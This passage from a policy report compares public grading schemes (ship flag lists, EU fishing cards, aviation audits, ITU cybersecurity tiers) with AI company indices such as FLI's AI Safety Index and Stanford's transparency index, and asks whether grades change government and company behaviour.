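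| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would take years and require help from governments. AI can now do much of the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses, so the figures for attackers' resources may already be out of date, and a company could fall a level without changing its security.

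The scale is useful to a company or regulator because it relates defences to a particular threat. Publishing a company's level is risky for the same reason. If a company were publicly rated at level 2, a criminal gang would know it had a good chance of getting in.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a grade could help a thief. Suppose there are five AI companies, an attack costs $1 million, and a stolen model is worth $5 million to the thief. An attack succeeds half the time against the weakest company and 5 per cent of the time against any of the others. A thief who cannot tell the companies apart has an average chance of 14 per cent, so the expected return is $700,000, which is less than the attack costs. If a grade reveals which company is weakest, the expected return rises to $2.5 million and the attack becomes worth attempting.

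The result depends on the model's value. If the model were worth $10 million, the thief would expect $1.4 million even from a random choice and would attack anyway. A foreign intelligence service can also investigate companies itself, so keeping a grade secret mainly protects against weaker attackers. Publication might embarrass the weak company into improving, but better security could take a year or more, and the thief could use the grade on the day it came out.

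Publishing a country's grade is safer than publishing a company's only if the country's grade covers many companies. In a country with one or two leading AI companies, a national average would nearly reveal each company's grade. The next table separates facts that would help an attacker from those that would not.

| Fact | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|
| Whether a law requires companies to protect model weights | Almost none, since laws are public |
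| Whether an inspector can enter and test a company's systems | Almost none, and it may deter an insider |
| Whether companies must report thefts and attempted thefts | Almost none |
| Whether every company had an outside review in the past year | Little |
| A named company's security level | High, because it identifies the easiest target |
| Weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed | Very high |
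| Where the weights are stored and who can reach them | Very high |

A public index could use the first four facts, as the Nuclear Security Index does, and leave the others to confidential reviewers. Governments therefore cannot reasonably reject every public grade by arguing that it would help thieves. But an index limited to these facts would mostly reward laws and institutions, and a country could score well even if its companies were easy to steal from. The fourth fact is the most valuable because it shows that someone has checked, though not how thoroughly.

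### What made the nuclear reviews work?

INPO's members believed that an accident at any plant could ruin them all, so each had a reason to help the weakest. Most were also regional monopolies when they founded it, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. They gave INPO enough money, about $99 million in 2010, to match the industry's salaries, and kept it out of lobbying. If a company ignored INPO's advice, its insurer could raise its premiums and the regulator could close its plant.

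The oil-spill inquiry warned that these conditions would be hard to reproduce. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators, keep it secret from one another and worry about antitrust law. The inquiry still recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. But the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group in 2011.

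The conditions are weakening even in nuclear power. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early for the company to commit fully. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, suggested that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced its benefits.

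AI companies meet some of the conditions. Only a few companies lead the field, so regular inspections would be practical, and a serious theft or accident could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete fiercely, and one company's engineers could learn valuable secrets while inspecting another's systems. A review team would therefore need staff who do not work for a rival, and it would lack much of the expertise that INPO gets from its borrowed inspectors. There is also no insurer with comparable power over AI companies.

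Between rival states the problem is worse, because an inspector who learns how a country protects its models also learns how to steal them. Confidential reviews of AI security are therefore more realistic within a country, or between close allies, than between the United States and China. Even within a country or between allies, the regulator should be able to read the full reports and act on them, which the NRC could not do with INPO's. The reviewers could also publish how many companies they inspected and what share of serious weaknesses the companies fixed on time. Neither figure would help a thief choose a target, and outsiders would have reason to question how thorough the reviews were if the results were always perfect.

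## Do graduated lists and staged disclosure work better than ranks?

Some rankers have tried a middle course between public ranks, which can cause resentment, and confidential reviews, which leave outsiders uninformed. They warn a government privately before publishing anything, or sort countries into a few grades and make clear how to move up. Governments have corrected serious faults under such schemes, mostly when they stood to lose trade. It is less clear whether the schemes work better than ranks, because almost nobody has run the same scheme both with ranks and without them.

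### How port authorities grade flags

Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country where its owner registered it, and that country's government is supposed to make sure the ship is safe. Some governments register ships for the fees and check very little. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of visiting foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which now has 27 members, including Canada. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner fixes serious faults. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 4.18 per cent ended in a detention.

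The authorities use three years of inspections to place each flag on a white, grey or black list. Simply comparing detention rates would be unfair to small fleets, because one or two unlucky inspections can change their rates a great deal. The authorities instead test whether a flag's record differs from a 7 per cent detention rate by more than chance would easily explain. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets two limits:

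Black limit = *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

White limit = *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

Here *N* is the number of inspections, *p* is 0.07 and *z* is 1.645. *Np* is the expected number of detentions at a rate of 7 per cent. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves that number. Multiplying it by 1.645 leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of crossing each limit by luck alone. The 0.5 corrects for detentions coming in whole numbers.

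For a flag with 100 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 7 and the standard deviation is √6.51, or about 2.55. The limits lie 1.645 standard deviations (4.2) plus a correction of 0.5 on either side of 7, at 11.7 and 2.3. A flag with 12 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with 2 or fewer goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. If the true risk of detention for a flag's ships were 7 per cent, the flag would have a 4.7 per cent chance of being put on the black list and a 2.6 per cent chance of being put on the white list.

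The formula also reproduces the published limits. For the Cayman Islands' 299 inspections, it gives 28.7 and 13.2, and the authorities published 29 and 13.

| Inspections in three years | White list | Black list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Not possible under the formula | 5 or more detentions (17%) |
| 100 | 2 or fewer (2%) | 12 or more (12%) |
| 1,000 | 56 or fewer (5.6%) | 84 or more (8.4%) |

The authorities need stronger evidence to condemn or praise a small fleet than a large one. This protects small fleets from bad luck, but it also makes the white list harder for them to reach. Panama is on the white list with a detention rate of 5.9 per cent across 5,731 inspections, while South Korea is on the grey list with a rate of 4.1 per cent across 219. One fewer detention would have put South Korea on the white list. Under the formula, a flag with fewer than 50 inspections cannot reach the white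 list even with no detentions. Poland and Canada are on it despite having fewer than 50, apparently because neither had any detentions.

In the latest lists, 40 flags are white, 19 grey and 10 black. Every flag could in principle be white, since flags are judged against a fixed rate and not ranked against each other. That rate, 7 per cent, is also fairly generous, as the actual average is about 4 per cent. Panama, for example, is worse than average but still on the white list.

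A formula also leaves less room for politics than the State Department's judgements about whether a government has made "significant" efforts. The Paris MoU suspended Russia's membership in May 2022, but Russia's flag is still on the grey list, with 5 detentions in 83 inspections. Latvia and Lithuania, both members in good standing, are on it too.

### Did the lists make ships safer?

A flag's grade affects how inspectors treat its ships. Ships can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if their flag is on the white list and its government has been through an international audit. Revised EU rules require member states to refuse entry to a ship if its flag is on the lowest list and port authorities have detained the ship more than twice in three years, according to a European Parliament summary. Shipowners therefore have a financial reason to prefer a well-graded flag, and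 governments that earn fees from them have a reason to protect their grade.

Some flags have improved a great deal. Turkey, for example, was on the black list in the early 2000s and is now on the white list. But Turkey was also seeking EU membership at the time, which could explain the improvement. The lists also cover every flag with enough inspections, so researchers have no ungraded group for comparison.

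There is better evidence that the inspections themselves help. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, inspectors found 63 per cent fewer faults than in the previous inspections of the same ships. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time. The study also tracked ships only after inspections, so it doesn't show whether giving a ship's flag a bad grade reduces faults.

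Owners can escape a flag's bad grade by changing flags. In *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff followed 7,500 ships over six years. Ships in worse condition were more likely to change flag and to change the private company that certifies them. Ships that had switched before were more likely to switch again. This fits the idea that owners switch to avoid inspections, but it does not prove that the lists caused the switching. A flag's grade can also improve without any ship becoming safer, because its worst ships may move to another flag.

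Owners of the most suspect ships can avoid the inspectors altogether. The lists count only ships that call at members' ports, and Paris MoU (2026) described a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and others that deliberately stay away. The Maritime Executive's *Paris MOU Safety Detentions Remain High Compared to Pre-Pandemic Era* reported that Gabon's registry attracted ships from the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil, but had too few inspections in Europe to receive a grade. Sanctions seem to have made it even easier for ships to change flags. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping an increasingly popular deceptive shipping tactic among sanctioned fleet* (2025) found that 36 per cent of the ships sanctioned that year had already changed flag, and that the average time to the first change had fallen from 85 days to 45.

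A flag's grade also depends on which of its ships visit a region. Sierra Leone is on the grey list in Europe, but the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List*, the equivalent for Asia and the Pacific, puts it in the lowest group after 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections. Vanuatu is on the European black list but in the middle group on the Tokyo list.

The detention rate in the Paris region has risen from about 3 per cent just before the pandemic to more than 4 per cent, although the number of badly graded flags has stayed low. The authorities have not traced the rise to a single cause. The lists may still have kept the rate lower than it would otherwise have been, but a short black list does not mean that ships are getting safer.

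The authorities have had doubts about the lists for years. In 2017 a workshop of inspection bodies from around the world agreed to consider replacing them with risk profiles of individual ships, according to gCaptain's *Port State Control Regimes Consider Doing Away With Famous White, Grey and Black Lists*. The Paris MoU decided in 2019 to keep grading flags but change the formula and rename the lists "high, medium and low performance". The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1146* (2025) sets out the EU's support for this change, which is now due in July 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) calls for the new method to be fair to flags with small fleets.

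The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* explains how the new approach will apply to the organisations that certify ships for governments. An organisation will go on the high list if its detention rate is better than average and on the low list if its rate is at least twice the average. Within each list, the authorities will order organisations alphabetically instead of ranking them, to make clear that the lists exist only to help inspectors choose ships. At present they also rank flags within each list, with the Cayman Islands first and Cameroon 69th. If they apply the same thresholds to flags, Panama will probably fall to the middle list.

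### Warning cards for illegal fishing

The European Union began using warning cards in 2012 to make other countries control illegal fishing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first holds private talks with a government whose controls seem weak. If the talks fail, the Commission issues a public warning, or yellow card, and usually gives the government six months to act, though it often extends the deadline. A government that still does too little gets a red card, and EU countries stop importing fish caught by its boats. The Commission lifts either card once it is satisfied with the reforms.

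Thailand went through most of these steps. The Commission held talks with Thai officials from 2011 and issued a yellow card in April 2015, according to its *EU acts on illegal fishing* (2015). At the same time, it cleared South Korea and the Philippines, which had reformed their laws after their own warnings. The yellow card carried no formal penalty, but a red card would have closed the EU market to Thailand, then the world's third-largest seafood exporter, according to SeafoodSource's *Thailand's yellow card for actions against illegal fishing lifted*.

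Four years of private talks had achieved too little, but within months of the public warning the government replaced its main fishing law. It also set up inspection centres at ports and required larger boats to carry satellite trackers. *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing* (Naiki and Rakpong, 2022) examines how these reforms followed from exchanges with the EU while the card was in force. The Commission lifted the card on 8 January 2019 (European Commission, *Ocean Euronews episode 2 illegal fishing*, 2019).

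Thailand faced other pressures besides the EU's card. The US State Department had put Thailand in Tier 3 for human trafficking in 2014, partly because of forced labour on fishing boats, and journalists had exposed slavery in the industry. Thailand had also lost its preferential EU tariffs in January 2015. Kadfak and Linke's *More than just a carding system* studies the card's effects on labour policy, which the EU's fishing rules do not directly cover. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Thailand’s Fisheries Management Transformation Is a Model for Fighting Illegal Fishing* (2022) nevertheless considered the EU's action the most important of several causes. Pew campaigns against illegal fishing, so it may be inclined to credit a policy it supports.

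The Environmental Justice Foundation, a campaign group that had worked with the Thai government since 2015, saw substantial improvements in monitoring and enforcement in practice, though it warned that some deficiencies remained (Stop Illegal Fishing's *EJF warns Thai government it must continue fighting against illegal fishing* (2019)). But the reforms were less secure after the EU lifted the card. Thai fishing businesses had complained about the new rules from the start, and in December 2024 the lower house of parliament voted to loosen parts of the 2015 law. Campaigners warned that this could bring back the old abuses. The EU could issue another card, but it would have to start the process again.

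The EU carried out its threat against Cambodia and Sri Lanka. Both received yellow cards in November 2012, and the EU banned Cambodia's fish from March 2014 and Sri Lanka's from January 2015. Sri Lanka, which had sold a great deal of tuna and swordfish to the EU, tightened its controls and got the ban lifted in June 2016. Cambodia still had its red card when Euronews (2019) reported on Thailand's success. Cambodia had sold hardly any fish to the EU, so the ban cost it little. The two countries differed in other ways, including how well their governments could control their fleets, but the contrast suggests that the red card mattered mainly because of the lost sales.

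A market penalty also makes the ranker's own interests matter more. The EU had not given China a card by 2025, though China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. China also sells the EU large amounts of seafood. EU officials may have had technical reasons, but critics have long suspected that the EU does not warn countries it considers too important.

### How aviation audits became public

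The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments on how well they oversee their airlines, pilots and airports. It began regular mandatory audits in 1999. The audited government received the full report, other governments saw a summary, and the public usually saw nothing. A government could choose to publish its own report, as Australia did (AeroSafety World, 2007). Canada's transport minister, Lawrence Cannon, urged other governments to do the same, but admitted that handling outside scrutiny takes time and effort.

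ICAO moved to publishing safety audit results in stages. In 2006 it announced that results would become public two years later, which gave governments time to correct their faults first (Aviation Week's *ICAO Sets Two-Year Timeframe To Publish Safety Audit Data*). AeroSafety World (2008) found that every member state had agreed to publication by mid-2008, though some released only a one-page chart. Advance notice seems to have helped ICAO win agreement even from governments that expected bad results, and letting them limit what they revealed probably helped too.

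ICAO now publishes a score for each area it audits, and anyone can compare countries on its website. It also puts a red flag on a country whose government has not quickly resolved a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* says the flag means that the government is not overseeing airlines and aircraft well enough, not necessarily that any of them is unsafe. ICAO still keeps its audits of airport and airline security confidential because, it says, publishing the gaps could help someone plan an attack.

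The United States runs a simpler scheme. Since 1992, its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* gives only two grades: Category 1 for countries that meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 for those that do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The FAA publishes the ratings partly to inform American travellers, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*.

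The FAA has downgraded allies as well as rivals. It moved Israel to Category 2 in 2008, five months after an inspection. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA lowers Israel's aviation safety standard rating to 2* reported that Israeli officials were already working with the FAA on a plan to correct the faults, and Israel regained Category 1 in 2012. Russia's downgrade in 2022 had little practical effect because the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reported that the FAA gave no specific reasons beyond Russia's failure to meet ICAO's standards, so Russia could dismiss the decision as political.

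Estimates of what a downgrade costs vary widely. After the FAA downgraded Mexico's air safety rating in 2021, the airlines' trade association estimated that Mexican airlines would lose 65 per cent of their revenue, or $9.32 billion, according to Hanna's *Mexico’s Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation* (2022). That is hard to believe, because existing flights continued and Mexican airlines also earn money at home. *Air Safety Rating Downgrade Less Damaging Than Expected*, in Mexico Business News, described airlines operating much as before. Mexican airlines still could not add routes, although American airlines could expand, and Mexico changed its aviation laws before regaining Category 1 in 2023.

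Thailand received bad grades from both ICAO and the FAA in 2015, the same year as its yellow card for fishing. ICAO auditors visited in January, and Thailand reportedly met only 21 of 100 criteria (Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*). Japan, South Korea and China then restricted new flights by Thai airlines. The Thai government created a new aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the red flag in October 2017. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, when no Thai airline was flying to the United States, and did not restore the rating until 2025.

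Thailand therefore satisfied the FAA much later than it corrected the fault that had made it lose flights. The FAA may also have been harder to satisfy, since it looked at other problems besides the one behind the red flag.

These cases are good evidence that governments improve their oversight after a bad grade, but it is much harder to show that better oversight prevented crashes. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a country with a poor regulator can go years without one, and better aircraft have made flying safer almost everywhere.

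### Why a UN agency dropped its ranks

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) ranked countries in earlier editions of its Global Cybersecurity Index, which supplies part of the Beijing AI safety score. In 2022 member states adopted resolutions recommending a change, and the 2024 edition sorted countries into five tiers instead. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that tiers let countries find their peers and see roughly where they stand.

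| Tier | Score out of 100 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1, role-modelling | 95 or more | 46 |
| 2, advancing | 85 to below 95 | 29 |
| 3, establishing | 55 to below 85 | 49 |
| 4, evolving | 20 to below 55 | 56 |
| 5, building | Below 20 | 14 |

The new tier names are gentle, even at the bottom. But 46 countries are in the top tier, so the grade does little to distinguish good performance from excellent, and those countries can no longer improve their grade.

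The change to tiers did not end the ranking of countries. ITU still publishes the scores, as the World Bank does for B-READY, so anyone can rank the countries. *Rwanda has shined in new cybersecurity index* (2024), in Rwanda's main English-language newspaper, The New Times, treated a place in Tier 1 as a "top ranking". Tiers also did not bring in many more governments. The number that returned ITU's questionnaire rose only from 150 to 152, and more than 40 of the 194 countries in the 2024 index did not return it.

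Introducing tiers also didn't change what the index measures. A government can get full marks on a question by supplying one supporting document, such as a web link or a photograph. ITU checks that the document is relevant but not how well a law works in practice, and no other country can see or dispute the evidence. About 90 per cent of the experts who set the weights came from governments. ITU warns that a high score does not mean a country is more secure. The ship inspectors' measure is much better because it is based on boarding the ships.

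### The grade or the penalty?

Most of these schemes give governments a chance to act before the worst grade appears, but they differ in how much warning they give and in what happens next.

| Scheme | Warning before a bad grade | Criteria and deadline | Way out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship lists | None, though governments learn of each detention | Exact formula, recalculated every year | Fewer detentions over three years | More inspections, some port bans |
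| EU fishing cards | Private talks, then a yellow card | Broad legal duties, usually six months to act | The Commission accepts the reforms | Ban on fish exports to the EU |
| ICAO red flag | The government sees the findings first | Published standards, a short time to act | ICAO confirms the correction | None from ICAO, but other governments may restrict flights |
| US aviation rating | Talks after an inspection | ICAO's standards, no fixed deadline | A new inspection | No new flights to the United States |
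| ITU tiers | Governments can check and correct their entries | Published scores, no deadline | A better score in the next edition | None |

A specific list of faults and a clear way out seem to be the most useful features, and Pakistan also had both on the FATF grey list. They let a minister tell colleagues exactly what to change and what the country will get for it. A deadline helps too, but only if the ranker is prepared to act when it passes.

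The evidence for private warnings is weaker. Four years of private talks with Thailand about fishing led to too little reform, and ICAO's confidential audits did not prevent the failures its auditors found there in 2015. But both cases ended in a public grade. Governments that fixed their faults quietly would not appear in the record, so private warnings probably work more often than these cases suggest.

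Penalties may explain much of the success. Thailand and Sri Lanka reformed when they could lose valuable fish exports, while Cambodia had little to lose and kept its red card for years. The ITU tiers carry no penalty, and there is no good evidence that they changed policy. But the threat of a penalty was often enough. Most countries with a yellow card have never received a red one, and South Korea and the Philippines reformed without any interruption to their trade.

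The staged process may have made those penalties easier to accept. A sudden ban on Thai fish in 2011 would have looked more protectionist than one that followed years of talks and a public warning. These cases can't show how much the stages helped, because the EU never imposed a ban without them.

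## Do public grades change what AI companies do?

Some rankers grade the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models instead of grading governments. The two best-known company indices are American. Their publishers have persuaded companies to reveal previously secret information, though several companies later became more secretive again. It is much harder to find a case where a grade changed how a company tests or releases its models.

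### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024) announced the results for six companies. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing (FLI, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). A safety framework is a company's plan for recognising when a model has become dangerous and deciding what to do about it.

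FLI's staff collect public evidence, such as companies' technical documents, test results and news reports, and send each company a survey. Seven outside reviewers then grade the companies in the areas they know best. They judge each company against fixed standards, not against the other companies. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each area, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, then averages the six results to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers agreed.

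The reviewers also decide how much weight to give each indicator. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered FLI's survey. If the reviewers weighted the indicators within each area equally, the survey would count for one sixtieth of the overall grade, and each of the four existential safety indicators would count for one twenty-fourth. Answering the survey would therefore add little to the grade directly, but the answers can also raise a company's marks in other areas.

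The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI risk as well as grading companies. When it announced the July 2025 grades, its president, Max Tegmark, called legally binding safety standards "the only solution". One indicator in its grading is whether a company endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. FLI publishes the evidence it gives reviewers, so anyone who suspects bias can examine it.

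A bigger limitation is that FLI has to assume companies' official statements are true. It also cannot grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough.

| Company | Based in | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
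| Google DeepMind | UK | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

The failing grades in 2026 went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best mark in that area was a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI.

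### What has improved since the first edition?

More companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) survey. The *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) already included a survey, but Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first. Three of the seven companies graded in July 2025 answered, according to the *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), and five of the same seven answered a year later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering in December 2025 and Meta in 2026, while xAI stopped. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which FLI added later, have never answered.

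Safety frameworks have also spread, though probably not because of the grades. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* credited Meta and xAI with publishing formal frameworks, which brought the total to five graded companies. But both had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Amazon and Microsoft made the same promise and also published frameworks, although the institute has never graded them. The total among graded companies was still five in July 2026, as the three Chinese companies and Mistral had published none.

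The five companies have since updated their frameworks, but FLI itself noted that legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the EU. A California law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework took effect in January 2026. Penalties under the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models were due to start that August. The prospect of fines gave companies a much stronger reason to rewrite their frameworks than a C grade did.

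The index is more likely to have influenced whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report dangers without losing their jobs. Sixteen of the 34 questions in the December 2025 survey were about these policies. Anthropic gave FLI details of its policy and promised to publish a version soon, which it had done by July 2026. However, the California law also protects employees who report serious risks, and it took effect between the two editions. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies. Meta gave details of its own, but the reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

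Overall scores have not improved. Seven of the eight companies in both of the latest editions scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index. FLI added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, while two reviewers left and one joined. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C means very little, because its score changed by only 0.03 points. The larger falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss, but the changes to the index could have contributed to those too.

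Another way to look for an effect is to check whether companies followed FLI's recommendations. In December 2025, FLI gave each company a list of improvements. Meta followed its advice to complete the survey. But seven months later, FLI was still asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to define measurable danger thresholds, and Z.ai to publish a safety framework. It was also still waiting for any company to get a truly independent review of its safety tests. Seven months is a short time for such changes, but so far companies have mostly followed the easiest advice.

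### The top companies weakened their pledges to pause

The four highest-graded companies have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but in the third version of its safety framework it promised only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor does not apply similar ones. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated from its own.

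One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's decision to remove its most demanding promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Anthropic's score may have barely risen, because its December score of 2.65 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. The reviewers also praised its framework as the most detailed, with clear definitions and risk levels. But Anthropic still got a better grade in the area that covers such promises, so the grade gave it little reason to keep the one it removed.

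There is a case for the companies making their pledges conditional, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. Many people doubted that any company would keep a promise to pause alone, and a conditional pledge that a company intends to keep could be worth more than an unconditional one that it would abandon under pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Their conditions include other leading companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. FLI objects that nobody has agreed to go first, and that the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause. But a better grade could not make up for a company losing its lead, so public grading seems poorly suited to solving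 this problem.

### Transparency improved, then declined

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. These include where its training data came from, how much energy it used and how it tests for risks. The index does not measure safety, so a company could score well by openly describing a dangerous model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the index's three editions.

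| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

In 2023 the researchers scored companies using only public information. Fortune (2023) reported scores of 48 for OpenAI, 36 for Anthropic and 12 for Amazon. For the next edition, the researchers asked companies to write reports covering all 100 indicators. In these reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

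The clearest evidence that a company index changed what companies did is the reports they wrote for it, which included facts that outsiders could not have found before. The average score rose over seven months, but companies did not necessarily become that much more open, since some of the new information was only that a company did not use human workers to create training data.

The index's average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but that exaggerates the decline. The researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, and these four averaged about 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points on average, from 55 to 49. Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral,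 no longer wrote their own reports, which would also have lowered their scores. Companies can include information that nobody else has, and across all the companies, the reports they wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers wrote.

Some of the decline was real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, revealed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its cloud provider. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it released its new model without the kind of technical report it had released with an earlier one. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, and its main model was no longer open for anyone to download.

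IBM rose from 64 to 95 over the same period. The three highest scores all went to companies that sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies disclose more because their customers take on some of the risks of using a model and want to know what they are buying. Five large developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues think they want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking might move a company out of last place without moving it near the top.

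The 2025 edition still led companies to disclose some new information. After seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their final scores averaged almost ten points above the drafts. Some also described publicly, for the first time, how they protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies now do this in general terms, which Wan and colleagues believe carries little security risk.

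### How companies replied to their grades

Few companies have disputed their grades in detail. Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open models, even though the businesses that download them can build in the safeguards they need. It also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. In eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, Tegmark replied that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

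Mistral's argument has some merit for tests of how a model behaves, since a customer may add safeguards after the test. But users can also remove safeguards from an open model, and a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral also did badly on the transparency index, where companies with open models scored higher on average.

Other companies mostly gave general answers. After the December 2025 grades, OpenAI told The American Bazaar that it shares its safety frameworks and research and keeps strengthening its protections. Google DeepMind said it would continue to innovate on safety as its models improved. xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies". Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and neither did Anthropic or Meta.

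The Chinese companies have sometimes responded to the rankers. Z.ai has answered FLI's last three surveys but did not reply to the Stanford researchers. DeepSeek has never answered FLI's survey but did respond to the draft score Stanford gave it. Their participation seems to depend on more than whether the ranker is American.

Companies gave the Stanford researchers more specific reasons for keeping information secret. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that details of its training data could help someone poison it with harmful material, and that figures on computing power could help competitors copy its methods. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not take part. One said it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although such companies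 had the highest scores.

### Are the grades fair to Chinese companies?

FLI admits that comparing Chinese and American companies fairly is difficult. American companies often publish voluntary promises, while Chinese companies more often follow laws, official standards and draft rules. FLI does not think it is obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises or to follow these rules and standards. A reviewer who looks mainly for published promises will tend to favour American companies.

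Since December 2025, FLI has given its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each area. DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) rose from failing grades in July 2025 to Ds when the summaries first appeared. But two new reviewers joined at the same time, including Yi Zeng, who had led the Beijing AI safety index. Both companies' grades then fell in July 2026, although FLI still provided the summaries and Zeng was still a reviewer. The extra information may have helped, but these results cannot show by how much.

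Language could also lower Chinese scores. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra search for documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but warn that they may still have missed some. They also compared their searches with an AI agent's. For Alibaba, the team and the agent each missed information that the other had found on 16 indicators, so both may have missed other things. Some indicators may also be based on American ways of working, since a Chinese company may report to its government through channels that the index does not count.

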